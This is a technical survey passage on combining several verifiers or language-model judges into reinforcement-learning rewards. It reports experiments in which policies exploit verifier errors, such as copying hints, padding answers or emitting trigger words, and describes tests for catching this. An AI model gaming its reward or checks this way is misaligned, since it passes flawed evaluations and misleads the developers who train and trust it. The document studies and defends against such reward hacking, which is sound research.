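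These runs compare a strict verifier alone with a strict verifier plus a second one that can accept answers the first rejects. They don't compare the max rule with the mean, which would give half the reward when only one verifier accepts. They show that giving full reward for a single acceptance can help training with one second verifier and wreck it with another, even when the two look almost the same on a fixed dataset.

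### Which false positives a policy learns to use

Gupta and Joshi conclude that training outcomes depend more on whether a policy can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs. Their cleanest evidence comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, which trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In some runs, an otherwise exact verifier accepted any response containing a particular word.

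| Built-in error | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

"Certainly" and "Python" earn the same reward, but reinforcing them had different side effects. Responses that start with "Certainly" usually continue with an ordinary worked solution, so the policy kept most of its arithmetic ability. Responses that mention Python tend to contain code followed by an invented output, so reinforcing the word also reinforced made-up numbers.

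The damage tracked how often the starting policy used the word, multiplied by the word's conditional advantage, which is roughly how much better responses with the word score than those without it. When the verifier accepted wrong responses containing a word only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit that word. This may be because a wrong response with the word then earns 0.5 on average, and an honest attempt earns more once the policy solves over half of the problems.

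Combining verifiers can remove that protection. Suppose each of three verifiers independently accepts a wrong response half the time if it contains a particular word. If one acceptance is enough, such a response passes 87.5% of the time. A policy that solves 70% of the problems would lose reward by using the word against one verifier, but gain reward by using it against all three. Under a majority rule, the wrong response would still pass only 50% of the time.

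More false positives don't always cause more damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* found that some patterns of error on one side of the true answer caused a collapse, while accepting errors on both sides caused only a plateau, even though the second error rate was strictly higher. The max rule accepts every wrong answer that any panel member accepts, but this alone doesn't prove that it trains a worse policy than that member would.

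Policies also exploit evaluator errors that nobody introduced deliberately. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve responses that began with a typical opening for reasoning. After a policy was trained against this judge, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, ten runs on mathematics problems differed only in their random seed, and five of them collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty outputs. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

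A judge can also be too lenient without such an obvious flaw. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the reference panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. Training against GPT-4o-mini sharply raised the scores it gave in medicine and science, but the panel's scores rose much less and then leveled off. The stronger judge cost much more to run, which gives developers a reason to put weak judges on a panel.

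Some natural false positives are nearly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared training with weak and strengthened program tests. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, and false positives made up 8.8% of the rewarded programs. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.2. The share of false positives did not grow during training.

Training can still improve a model when a large share of the accepted answers are false positives. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) used checks that catch some mistakes but cannot confirm that an answer is right. Before training, between 21% and 73% of the accepted answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model were wrong, depending on the benchmark. Ordinary GRPO still raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts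 on all five benchmarks and at both model sizes. The average for the smaller model rose from 46.9% to 48.9%.

A method that lowers the probability of rejected responses and treats accepted ones as unlabeled did better, reaching an average of 52.9%. Rejections were the more reliable signal because an answer that fails a necessary check must be wrong, while one that passes may still be wrong. Under the max rule, by contrast, a single acceptance overrides any number of rejections.

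### How a common exploit takes over

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) gave a small Qwen model the task of replacing every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the correct last two digits, so copying the hint always passed. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

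In the experiment, the policy ended up copying the hint about 44 times as often as it answered correctly. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty predicts that this ratio should stay where it started, because correct responses and copied hints both earn a reward of 1.

Moya and colleagues explain the shift with an equation for idealized training, in which the policy follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Write g_C, g_W and g_R for the directions in which the parameters must move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses more likely. Then the logarithm of the ratio of wrongly accepted to correct responses changes at the rate

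p(1 − p) · [(g_W − g_C) · (g_C − g_R) + q·|g_W − g_C|²].

The first term in the bracket is positive if learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also makes the exploit more likely relative to correct responses. The second term is never negative and grows with q, because when the exploit is more common, more of the rewarded examples contain it.

In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable parameter per response and one response of each kind. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the exploit gains on the correct response exactly when it already makes up more than half of the accepted responses. Moya and colleagues ran experiments on simpler decision problems, using policies whose responses share parameters, and their results also depended on the starting share. When 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, correctness rose with the reward. At 30% it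 rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

The combination rule therefore has a second effect, because it determines q at the start of training. In the earlier example with three verifiers and a hard prompt, 56% of accepted answers are wrong if one acceptance is enough, and 7% if a majority must accept. If all those errors came from one exploit, only the first rule would start training with q above the threshold of one half. When the errors have many unrelated causes, the reward for wrong answers is spread across many habits, which may be why GRPO still helped in the experiments by Xu, He and colleagues even when most accepted answers were wrong.

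In the language-model experiment, Moya and colleagues taught the policy the exploit before reinforcement learning began and put the material for it in every prompt. The result therefore shows how an exploit spreads once it is common, but not how a policy discovers one.

### Verifiers that score too high

The max rule never gives a response a lower score than the mean does, so it pushes scores upward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether upward errors do more harm than downward ones. The task was to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by naming which of ten features caused the decision. A program could compute exactly which features mattered by checking all 124,416 combinations. The true score combined precision (how many of the named features mattered) with recall (how many of the features that mattered were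 named).

Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against various faulty verifiers, while an exact verifier separately scored every response. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table has two figures, they come from two runs.

| What the training verifier did | True score after training | Features named per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Computed the exact score | 0.838, 0.905 | 3.9, 3.8 |
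| Checked whether the named features were enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 7.5, 8.6 |
| Measured recall only | 0.692 | 7.4 |
| Checked the decision but not the reasons | 0.714 | 4.6 |
| Misread each feature with a probability of 15% | 0.678, 0.648 | 4.3, 4.5 |
| Applied rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 3.3, 4.5 |
| Used a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 | 4.2 |

The second and third verifiers had no penalty for irrelevant features, so the policy learned to name nearly every feature. In the first run of the sufficiency check, the verifier's score on held-out cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The verifier that ignored reasons soon gave every response full marks, which left 137 of the 150 steps with no learning signal.

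Random misreading also lowered the true score by a similar amount. With ten features, a 15% chance of misreading each one corrupts about 80% of responses. But the misreading didn't produce longer lists of features, so the lower score came from a diluted signal rather than an exploit. After adjusting for how often each verifier misranked responses and how many steps had a learning signal, Arunkumar and colleagues found that verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of misranking as those that scored too low.

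A second implementation confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency check caused 0.02 to 0.10 points of damage in each of the ten repeat runs, compared with 0.22 in the original setup. Changes in numerical precision and adapter size did not explain the difference.

A judge can inflate scores without harming training. At the start of one run, the language-model judge gave the policy's explanations 0.884 on average when they deserved 0.731, so Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the policy to exploit it. But the judge mostly ranked explanations correctly, and the run ended level with the one that used the exact verifier. This fits the earlier point that inflation shared by all responses does not affect which one wins.

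This evidence is indirect, since every run used a single verifier. It also shows that a combined score can hide a weakness. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the models on 14 real access policies, the one that had learned to name almost everything had the highest overall score, 0.779, because its recall of 0.965 made up for a lower precision of 0.702.

### Weights that follow a judge's confidence

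The best evidence that response-dependent weights can help comes from Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (a different paper from Soumik's of the same main title). Their method, RaRE, uses two language-model judges that rate a response from 1 to 5 against a rubric. It reads the probability p_j(k) that judge j assigns to each rating k, and computes an expected rating, a variance and a confidence:

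E_j = 1·p_j(1) + … + 5·p_j(5),

V_j = (1 − E_j)²·p_j(1) + … + (5 − E_j)²·p_j(5),

c_j = 1/(1 + V_j).

The reward is the confidence-weighted mean rating, divided by 5:

R = (c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) / (5(c₁ + c₂)).

A judge that puts all its probability on one rating has a variance of 0 and a confidence of 1. The variance is largest when the probability is split evenly between 1 and 5, where it reaches 4 and gives a confidence of 0.2. One judge can therefore have at most five times the weight of the other.

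A judge that is sure of a 1 counts as much as one that is sure of a 5, so the weights don't follow the score directly. But the rating limits how unsure a judge can be. A judge with an expected rating of E can have a variance of at most (E − 1)(5 − E), which is largest at 3 and zero at 1 and 5. A judge's weight therefore tends to rise as its rating moves away from 3 in either direction, as with the confidence weights in the earlier classification.

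The formula limits how much a response can gain from this. In the most favorable case, one judge gives a 5 with certainty and the other averages about 1.9 from a mixture of 1s and 5s. The weighting premium is 0.18 on the reward's scale, whereas the max rule can produce one of 0.4.

RaRE also discards responses on which the judges' ratings differ by more than a threshold. It replaces the reward for these responses with the group's mean, which makes the advantage zero. In the medical experiments, the threshold was 1.2 rating points, and confidence weights could raise the reward for a remaining response by at most 0.08. The filter thus removes the cases where these weights could do the most harm.

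Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria.

| Training reward | Judges | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 0.257 |
| Single judge | GPT-4o-mini (best of five) | 0.339 |
| Single judge | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| Mean | Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.307 |
| Mean, disagreements dropped | Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.347 |
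| Mean, disagreements dropped | DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 0.295 |
| Confidence weights | DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 0.330 |
| Confidence weights, disagreements dropped | DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 0.364 |

Training with confidence weights alone did slightly worse than training with either of the two judges. RaRE, which also drops disagreements between judges, beat each judge used alone, and its 95% interval of 0.353 to 0.374 lies above the best judge's interval. GPT-4o-mini judged answers for training some of these models and also graded the results, but RaRE still ranked first when a judge from another developer regraded the answers.

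The evidence that the weights themselves help comes from the two rows for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini with disagreements dropped, where the score rises from 0.295 with the plain mean to 0.364 with RaRE. But the two rows differ in their ratings as well as their weights. The plain mean uses whole-number ratings, while RaRE uses expected ratings such as 3.7, which distinguish more finely between responses. A run with expected ratings and equal weights would separate the two effects.

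Another test compared ways of measuring confidence on 1,000 HealthBench prompts with disagreements dropped. RaRE's formula scored 0.336. When the weight was the probability of the judge's most likely rating, the score fell to 0.214. A "winner-takes-all" version, which used only the rating from the judge with the highest such probability, scored 0.198. Both alternatives did worse than the untrained model, which scored 0.266.

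The winner-takes-all version uses the more confident judge's rating even when it is the lower one, so it differs from the max rule. Its failure is also weak evidence against relying on one judge at a time, since weighting both judges by the same measure of confidence did almost as badly.

The size of that drop is puzzling. The probability of the most likely rating also lies between 0.2 and 1, so both weighted formulas keep the reward within 0.08 of the mean of the two expected ratings. GRPO can magnify small differences within a group, but 0.12 is a large gap in the final score to explain that way. The tests of the disagreement threshold also gave uneven results. With Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping no responses gave 0.314, dropping 2% gave 0.273 and dropping 5% gave 0.330. The HealthBench intervals come from resampling the test prompts and leave out variation between training runs, which could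 be as large as these effects.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Liu and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds. The full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that is not statistically significant. Confidence weights alone scored 0.372, below the 0.400 for GPT-4o-mini by itself. Together, the results support dropping disagreements more strongly than they support using confidence weights.

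Neither mechanism helps with an error that both judges share, such as a possible bias toward length. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge raised the average response length from 1,610 to 3,869 characters, and training with only DeepSeek raised it to 4,260.

### When fixed weights fail too

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models on medical questions with rubrics in which each criterion had a fixed weight and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. On HealthBench, the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage of such criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The appropriateness score uses separate, physician-written criteria for whether the response makes the right decision for the patient.

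The model wrote about four times as much after training as before. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. Two judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

The policy had learned to make up for missing key advice by adding minor items. Under fixed weights, a reminder to drink fluids can earn as much reward as a correct decision about emergency care, and it is much easier to write. A test on the untrained model's answers had already shown this incentive: naming an extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

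Compensation is a separate problem from weights that rise with the score, but such weights make it worse. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, each scored 0 or 1, and a response meets all except the decisive one. With equal fixed weights, the omission lowers the score by 0.1, which the policy can recover by meeting one easy criterion elsewhere. With softmax weights at τ = 0.5, the omission lowers the score by only 0.015, because the failed criterion also loses weight. Under the max rule, it doesn't lower the score at all.

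The control runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* rule out several other explanations. Changing the fixed weights left appropriateness at 25.3. Shortening the answers by 42% left it at 27.1, and a KL penalty restored it only by stopping the model from learning. Appropriateness reached 36.7 when the judge gave one score for the same list of criteria as a whole. Counting a group of criteria only if every criterion in it was met also helped.

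The way of combining criteria therefore matters even without response-dependent weights, but it accounts for less than half of the loss. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributed a similar reversal to incomplete rubrics, which could explain part of the remaining loss. The effect also varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in creative and other writing tasks. Language-model judges gave all of these scores, including those based on the physicians' criteria.

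Adaptive weights can reduce compensation if they shift toward neglected goals. Yuan and colleagues, who documented the short, well-formatted wrong answers described earlier, tested a rule that multiplies three factors to set each reward's weight. The first is large when the reward's recent average is below the others', the second when the reward varies a lot relative to its average, and the third when the reward has stopped improving. The rule updates the weights only at intervals and from smoothed batch statistics, so a single response barely affects them.

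The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal and fixed | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Training with fixed weights made the model worse at mathematics. The adaptive rule improved its accuracy, but with lower scores for format and length. A developer who looked only at the average of the three scores would have chosen the fixed weights, which averaged 75.4 against 66.8 for the adaptive rule. The contrast was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose accuracy rose from 8.5 to 15.9 with fixed weights and to 18.6 with adaptive ones.

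The fixed weights in this comparison gave accuracy no more weight than length, which few developers would want. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues described earlier, fixed weights that favored accuracy matched an adaptive rule's accuracy but produced longer answers. Some of the adaptive rule's advantage in mathematics may therefore come simply from giving accuracy more weight.

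## Testing a weighting rule before training

The evaluators and the weighting formula exist before training starts, so a developer can test them without training a policy. Each test below starts from a few hundred prompts, several responses to each from the starting policy, and a log of every evaluator's score, every weight and the combined reward. Researchers developed most of these tests for single evaluators or fixed weights, so the steps that deal with changing weights are adaptations.

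### Edits that should not raise the reward

An edit test changes a response in a way that should not improve it, then scores both versions. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool for testing language-model judges, makes some edits that preserve the meaning and should leave the score unchanged, and others that alter the meaning and should change the score. In preliminary experiments with four judges and four benchmarks, no judge was uniformly reliable. *RubricRobustness* takes answers that a grader has already scored and damages them by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text.

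With response-dependent weights, the change in reward has two parts. If s and w are the scores and weights before the edit, and s′ and w′ are those after it, then

change in reward = Σ w_j(s′_j − s_j) + Σ (w′_j − w_j)s′_j,

where both sums run over the evaluators. The first sum is the change with the old weights, and the second is the effect of the shift in weights. Suppose an edit turns the mediocre response from the running example, which both judges score at 0.5, into the exploit, with scores of 0.95 and 0.1. With softmax weights at τ = 0.5, the reward rises from 0.50 to 0.82. Only 0.025 of the increase comes from the scores, and 0.29 comes from the shift of weight to the lenient judge. If many worthless edits show this pattern, the weighting rule is creating most of the incentive.

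The edit test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 300 clinical cases and fixed weights, so the second sum is always zero. It scored each edited answer with the usual sum of criteria and with two other ways of combining them. The table shows the average change in reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Criteria summed | Groups in which all criteria must hold | One score for the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
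| Name an item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase shows how much rewording alone changes the score. Naming an item adds 7.3 points (95% interval 5.9 to 8.7), clearly more than the effect of rewording, but the penalty for deleting the key advice is no larger than that effect. The other two methods remove most of the reward for naming items, but neither penalizes the deletion much.

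The log should keep each evaluator's scores separately, because a criterion that sounds sensible can measure the wrong thing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tried a criterion for whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. The judge marked it unmet for 54% of the original answers. Removing the sentence with the key advice barely changed that rate, to 57%, but adding rubric terms raised it to 82%.

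An edit test shows which edits are rewarded, but this doesn't always predict what training will do. Naming an item raised the score by 2.4 points in dialogue and 1.3 in writing and lowered it by 0.8 in science, yet training did more harm in science than in dialogue. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the score by 10.8 points in science, which might explain the harm there, but it raised the score by 18.9 points in writing, where training improved the answers.

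Evaluators can also have different blind spots. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) edited solutions to mathematics problems and scored them with two process reward models, which rate the individual steps of a solution. Edits that preserved the meaning lowered the scores by at most 0.04 on average. For edits that changed the meaning, the last two columns below show how the combined reward would change if both models had started from the same score and every solution's score had changed by the average amount.

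| Edit | Qwen model | Skywork model | Mean | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated content | −0.78 | −0.15 | −0.47 | −0.15 |
| Changed numbers | −0.85 | −0.45 | −0.65 | −0.45 |
| Shuffled question | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.20 |
| Removed question | −0.07 | −0.20 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

The Skywork model is less sensitive to three of the edits, and the Qwen model is less sensitive to the fourth. Under the max rule, the reward for each kind of error depends on whichever model is worse at detecting it. Testing the two models separately and picking the one with the better average would not reveal this.

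*Reward Under Attack* discards a pair if the edit didn't clearly introduce the intended corruption or if a manual review finds some other difference. *Reward Auditor* (2025) compares each original with its edited version in a paired statistical test. It looks at shifts in the reward model's confidence as well as reversed preferences, and reports both significance and effect size. With enough samples even a trivial shift is statistically significant, so whether an edit matters should be judged by its effect size.

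### Fuzzing with answers known to be wrong

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of deliberately awkward inputs to find bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers for arithmetic, for code and for tool calls written in JSON, a structured text format. A program takes tasks with known answers and makes specific changes to the answers, such as stating two contradictory results, repeating a JSON key or printing the expected output without computing it. The program records which answers it made wrong, so no human has to label them. Each answer then goes to a deliberately buggy verifier and a strict one, and the log yields the following measures.

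| Measure | Answers counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Wrong and accepted | All wrong answers |
| False negative rate | Right and rejected | All right answers |
| Disagreement rate | The two verifiers differ | All answers |
| Exploit-candidate rate | The buggy verifier accepts and the strict one rejects | All answers |
| Coverage | The verifier can parse the answer | All answers |

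The buggy arithmetic verifier accepted 83% of wrong answers, the JSON one 87% and the code one 56%, while the strict versions accepted none. Ray wrote the bugs and chose the mutations, so these rates don't estimate how common such errors are in practice. The breakdown by mutation is more useful because it shows which check to add. For arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut false positives from 100 to 28 out of 120. A check for contradictory answers removed none of the remaining 28, but a stricter comparison of numbers removed them all.

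An evaluator's false positive rate can be misleadingly low if it can't read the test cases, so it helps to check coverage, the share of cases it can read. Ray also ran existing open-source tools on some of the cases, and jsonschema, a JSON validator, accepted none of the 80 wrong tool calls. But it hadn't parsed any of them, so the test doesn't show how it handles wrong calls that it can read. A useful test set also needs both right and wrong answers, and Ray's JSON cases included no right ones, so the false negative rate is undefined.

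Two mathematics verifiers in the same experiment show how fuzzing can test a combination. Both accepted all 40 right answers. The one based on SymPy, a mathematics library, rejected all 60 wrong ones, but math-verify accepted ten of them. Those ten mentioned the right value in passing without marking a final answer, so they count as wrong only if the task requires a marked final answer. Under the max rule, adding math-verify to the SymPy verifier would have caused the combination to accept ten wrong answers without gaining any right ones.

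For a larger panel, the most informative number is how many wrong answers exactly one evaluator accepts. Suppose that out of 200 wrong answers, three verifiers all reject 150, one verifier alone accepts 36, two accept 8 and all three accept 6. The max rule accepts 50, or 25%, while a majority rule accepts 7% and a unanimous rule 3%. The 36 can then be sorted by verifier and mutation. If 30 of them involve the same verifier and the same mutation, a policy could learn that pattern easily. The 6 that all three accept are shared errors, which fuzzing can reveal because it doesn't rely on the evaluators to identify wrong answers. For graded scores, a wrong answer can count as accepted if an evaluator scores it higher than it typically scores a right one.

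A second round should start from the successful exploits. When Ray kept the answers that only the buggy verifier accepted and mutated them further, the exploit-candidate rate reached 100% for all three kinds of task after one round. In another test, a search given only the reward found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and within four queries in all of them. The search chose from a small fixed set of templates, so a real policy may need more attempts, but training gives it many thousands.

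### Picking the best of K responses

A selection test approximates a small amount of optimization without changing the policy. For each prompt, the tester takes K responses, selects the one with the highest combined reward, and grades it with a reference measure. The tester then selects by the plain mean instead, and repeats both versions for larger K. The next table shows the results for the running example, assuming true qualities of 0.7 for the good response, 0.5 for the mediocre one and 0.1 for the exploit, which the starting policy produces 1% of the time.

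| K | Reward of the winner, max rule | Quality of the winner, max rule | Quality of the winner, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 256 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

At K = 4, the max rule looks almost as good as the mean, and a developer who stopped testing there would probably approve it. At K = 64, the responses it selects are worse than randomly chosen ones, even though the reward has kept rising.

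If quality drops with the rule being tested but not with the mean, the weights are the cause. If it drops with both, the evaluators share an error or one of them has a very large error, and changing the weights may not be enough. If it drops with neither, the rule has passed only up to the largest K tested.

One batch of N responses per prompt is enough for every K up to N. Rank them from the lowest combined reward (1) to the highest (N). If there are no ties, the response at rank i is the best of K random draws with probability

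(i − 1 choose K − 1) / (N choose K).

With N = 4 and K = 2, the probabilities from lowest to highest are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Averaging the reference scores with these weights gives the expected quality of the winner. This requires a reference score for every response, which is expensive if experts do the grading. It is cheaper to draw K responses at random and have the experts grade only the winner under each rule.

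### Scoring each response with the others' weights

An exploit that depends on favorable weights should lose reward when scored with the weights that other responses received. Economists use this idea to check data envelopment analysis, which gives each unit its own most favorable weights. According to *Four Essays on Data Visualization and Anomaly Detection of Data Envelopment Analysis* (Ashkiani, 2019), Sexton and colleagues proposed the check in 1986 to find units that score highly only because of unusual weights. Doyle and Green, who compared an extreme case to "a car with the best engine but no wheels", later called such units mavericks.

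Appa, Argyris and Williams (2006), in *A methodology for cross-evaluation in DEA*, set out the calculation. The cross-efficiency h_jk is unit j's score with the weights that are best for unit k, and h_jj is its score with its own best weights. If e_j is the average of unit j's cross-efficiencies, Doyle and Green's maverick index is

M_j = (h_jj − e_j) / e_j.

The index is therefore the relative gain a response gets from choosing its own weights. In the running example, suppose the exploit puts all its weight on the lenient judge and the other two responses choose equal weights. The cross-efficiencies are then as follows.

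| Response | With the exploit's weights | With the good response's weights | With the mediocre response's weights | Average from the other two | Maverick index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit (0.95, 0.1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Good (0.7, 0.7) | 0.74 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Mediocre (0.5, 0.5) | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

The exploit stands out, although it and the good response had tied at 1 with their own weights. (Appa and colleagues include the unit's own score in the average, which lowers the indexes to 0.20 and 0.10 without changing the order.)

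However, the result depends on which of the good response's many optimal weightings the solver returns. If the solver puts all of the good and mediocre responses' weight on the strict judge, the exploit's average falls to 0.14 and its index rises to 6. If it instead favors the lenient judge as much as possible without lowering either response's own score, the exploit's average is 1 and its index is 0.

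A common remedy breaks ties between optimal weightings with a second goal. "Aggressive" versions choose the optimal weights that make the other units look worst, and "benevolent" versions choose those that make them look best. In the example, the exploit gets an index of 6 or 0, depending on the version. Appa and colleagues instead score each unit with every optimal weighting. The example has three extreme weightings, and averaging over them gives the exploit an index of 0.40 and the good response 0.10.

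Softmax weights avoid the problem because the formula gives each response exactly one set of weights. At τ = 0.5, the exploit earns 0.82 with its own weights and 0.525 with those of the other two responses, while the good response earns 0.7 either way. The developer can sort responses by the difference between what they earn with their own weights and with the others' weights, then read those at the top. For reward models with arbitrary zero points, this difference is safer than the index, because adding a constant to all scores changes the average in the index's denominator.

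A maverick is not always a bad response, since an excellent answer that only one judge understands would also get a high maverick index. Ashkiani cites a warning from Sexton and colleagues that an unusual mix deserves attention but doesn't prove inefficiency. Ashkiani adds that researchers disagree about what a maverick is and that the usual indexes don't reliably detect what their definitions describe.

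The index also depends on which responses are common in the group. In a group with three copies of the exploit and one good response that chooses equal weights, each exploit has an index of 0.09 and the good response has 0.36, so the test would flag the wrong response. The test therefore works best on responses from the starting policy, before an exploit has spread.

### Auditing the evaluators with graded examples

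Arunkumar and colleagues audited their faulty verifiers with texts whose true scores they could compute exactly. For each of 60 cases, they wrote six kinds of explanation. One named exactly the features that caused the decision, one named half of them, and one named all ten features. The other three gave only the decision, the wrong decision, or irrelevant features.

The audit measures selection error and the signed gap. Selection error is the probability that the verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two texts with different true scores, with ties counted as half. The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the average true score, so a positive gap means that the verifier's scores are too high on average. A short pilot run with the policy measures the share of training steps in which the sampled responses get different rewards and so give GRPO a learning signal.

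| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps with a learning signal | What training did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked whether the named features were enough | 0.21 | +0.19 | 55%, 66% | Policy padded its lists |
| Measured recall only | 0.19 | +0.05 | 50% | Policy padded its lists |
| Checked only the decision | 0.45 | +0.16 | 9% | Learning mostly stopped |
| Misread each feature with a probability of 15% | 0.19 | −0.06 | 100% | Noise diluted the signal |
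| Language-model judge | 0.09 | −0.07 | 83% | Little or no harm |
| Applied rules with one missing | 0.07 | −0.08 | 89%, 97% | Little or no harm |

Three of these verifiers have almost the same selection error, but the policy learned to pad its explanations only when trained with either of the two generous ones. The verifier that checked only the decision was also too generous, but it rarely gave a learning signal. The judge's low selection error correctly predicted little harm, although Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the policy to exploit the judge.

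They also fitted a formula for the damage, meaning the true score lost compared with exact rewards. With s for selection error and u for the share of steps with a learning signal,

damage ≈ 1.81·s·u for generous verifiers, and 0.77·s·u for harsh ones.

For the first run of the first verifier in the table, the formula gives 0.21 and the actual damage was 0.20. For the verifier that checked only the decision, it gives 0.07, less than half the actual 0.16.

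Both the formula and the audit behind the table's figures were fitted after the original runs. The second implementation is a better test because Arunkumar and colleagues recorded predictions for it in advance. The same kinds of failure recurred, but the constants fell to 0.57 and 0.18, so the audit is better for predicting the kind of failure than its severity.

To test a weighting rule, the developer should audit the combined reward as well as each evaluator. In the running example, with the true qualities assumed above, the max rule gets two of the three pairs wrong because it ranks the exploit above both other responses. The mean gets one wrong because it ranks the exploit above only the mediocre response. The signed gap is +0.28 for the max rule and +0.14 for the mean. The gap needs a reference measure on the same scale, because adding a constant to every reward would change the gap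 without affecting training.

### Exploits that the starting policy never writes

A selection test can detect an exploit only if it appears among the responses sampled from the starting policy. With 300 prompts and 64 responses to each, the chance of seeing an exploit that occurs once in a million responses is about 2%. In the earlier example, training under the max rule with β = 0.02 raised such an exploit to 41% of responses. Increasing K doesn't help much, because selecting the best of K responses changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most log K − (K − 1)/K. Matching a training run that reaches a divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 responses per prompt.

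Edits, mutations and audit texts can include responses that the policy never writes, but only those that someone thought of. Arunkumar and colleagues included explanations that named every feature, which is close to what the policy later learned to do. Without these texts, the audit could easily have missed the problem. Automated searches depend less on guesswork because they don't need a prepared list of suspicious features. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use a reward model as its own adversary to find its blind spots. For a panel, such a search could look for responses that one evaluator scores highly and the others reject.

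Even when a test finds a weakness, a small pilot run can make it look harmless. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a Phi model against the verifier that encouraged padding, and the damage was only 0.017, too small to distinguish from zero. When they repeated the run with the same verifier but started from a more capable version of the model, the damage was 0.087. A pilot with a weak model is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one won't exploit the verifier.

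## Detecting the problem during and after training

A weighting rule can pass every test before training and still fail later, because the policy may start writing responses that none of the tests included. The combined reward rises in both good and bad runs, so to detect this failure a developer needs the separate scores behind it and at least one measure of quality that isn't used to compute it.

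### What to log and plot

For every response, the log should include the prompt, the response text, the training step, each evaluator's raw score and weight, and the combined reward. It should also include any rescaled scores or normalized rewards, because normalization changes the effective weights.

Some rules leave gaps in this log because they don't run every evaluator. LASeR uses one reward model per batch, and a fallback verifier checks only the answers that the first verifier rejected. The developer can fill the gaps by running all the evaluators on a random sample of responses, say one in twenty. Rubric scores are easier to log in full because a judge can grade every criterion in one call. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric Dropout*, so they could log all the scores without extra calls, even when the reward used only some of them.

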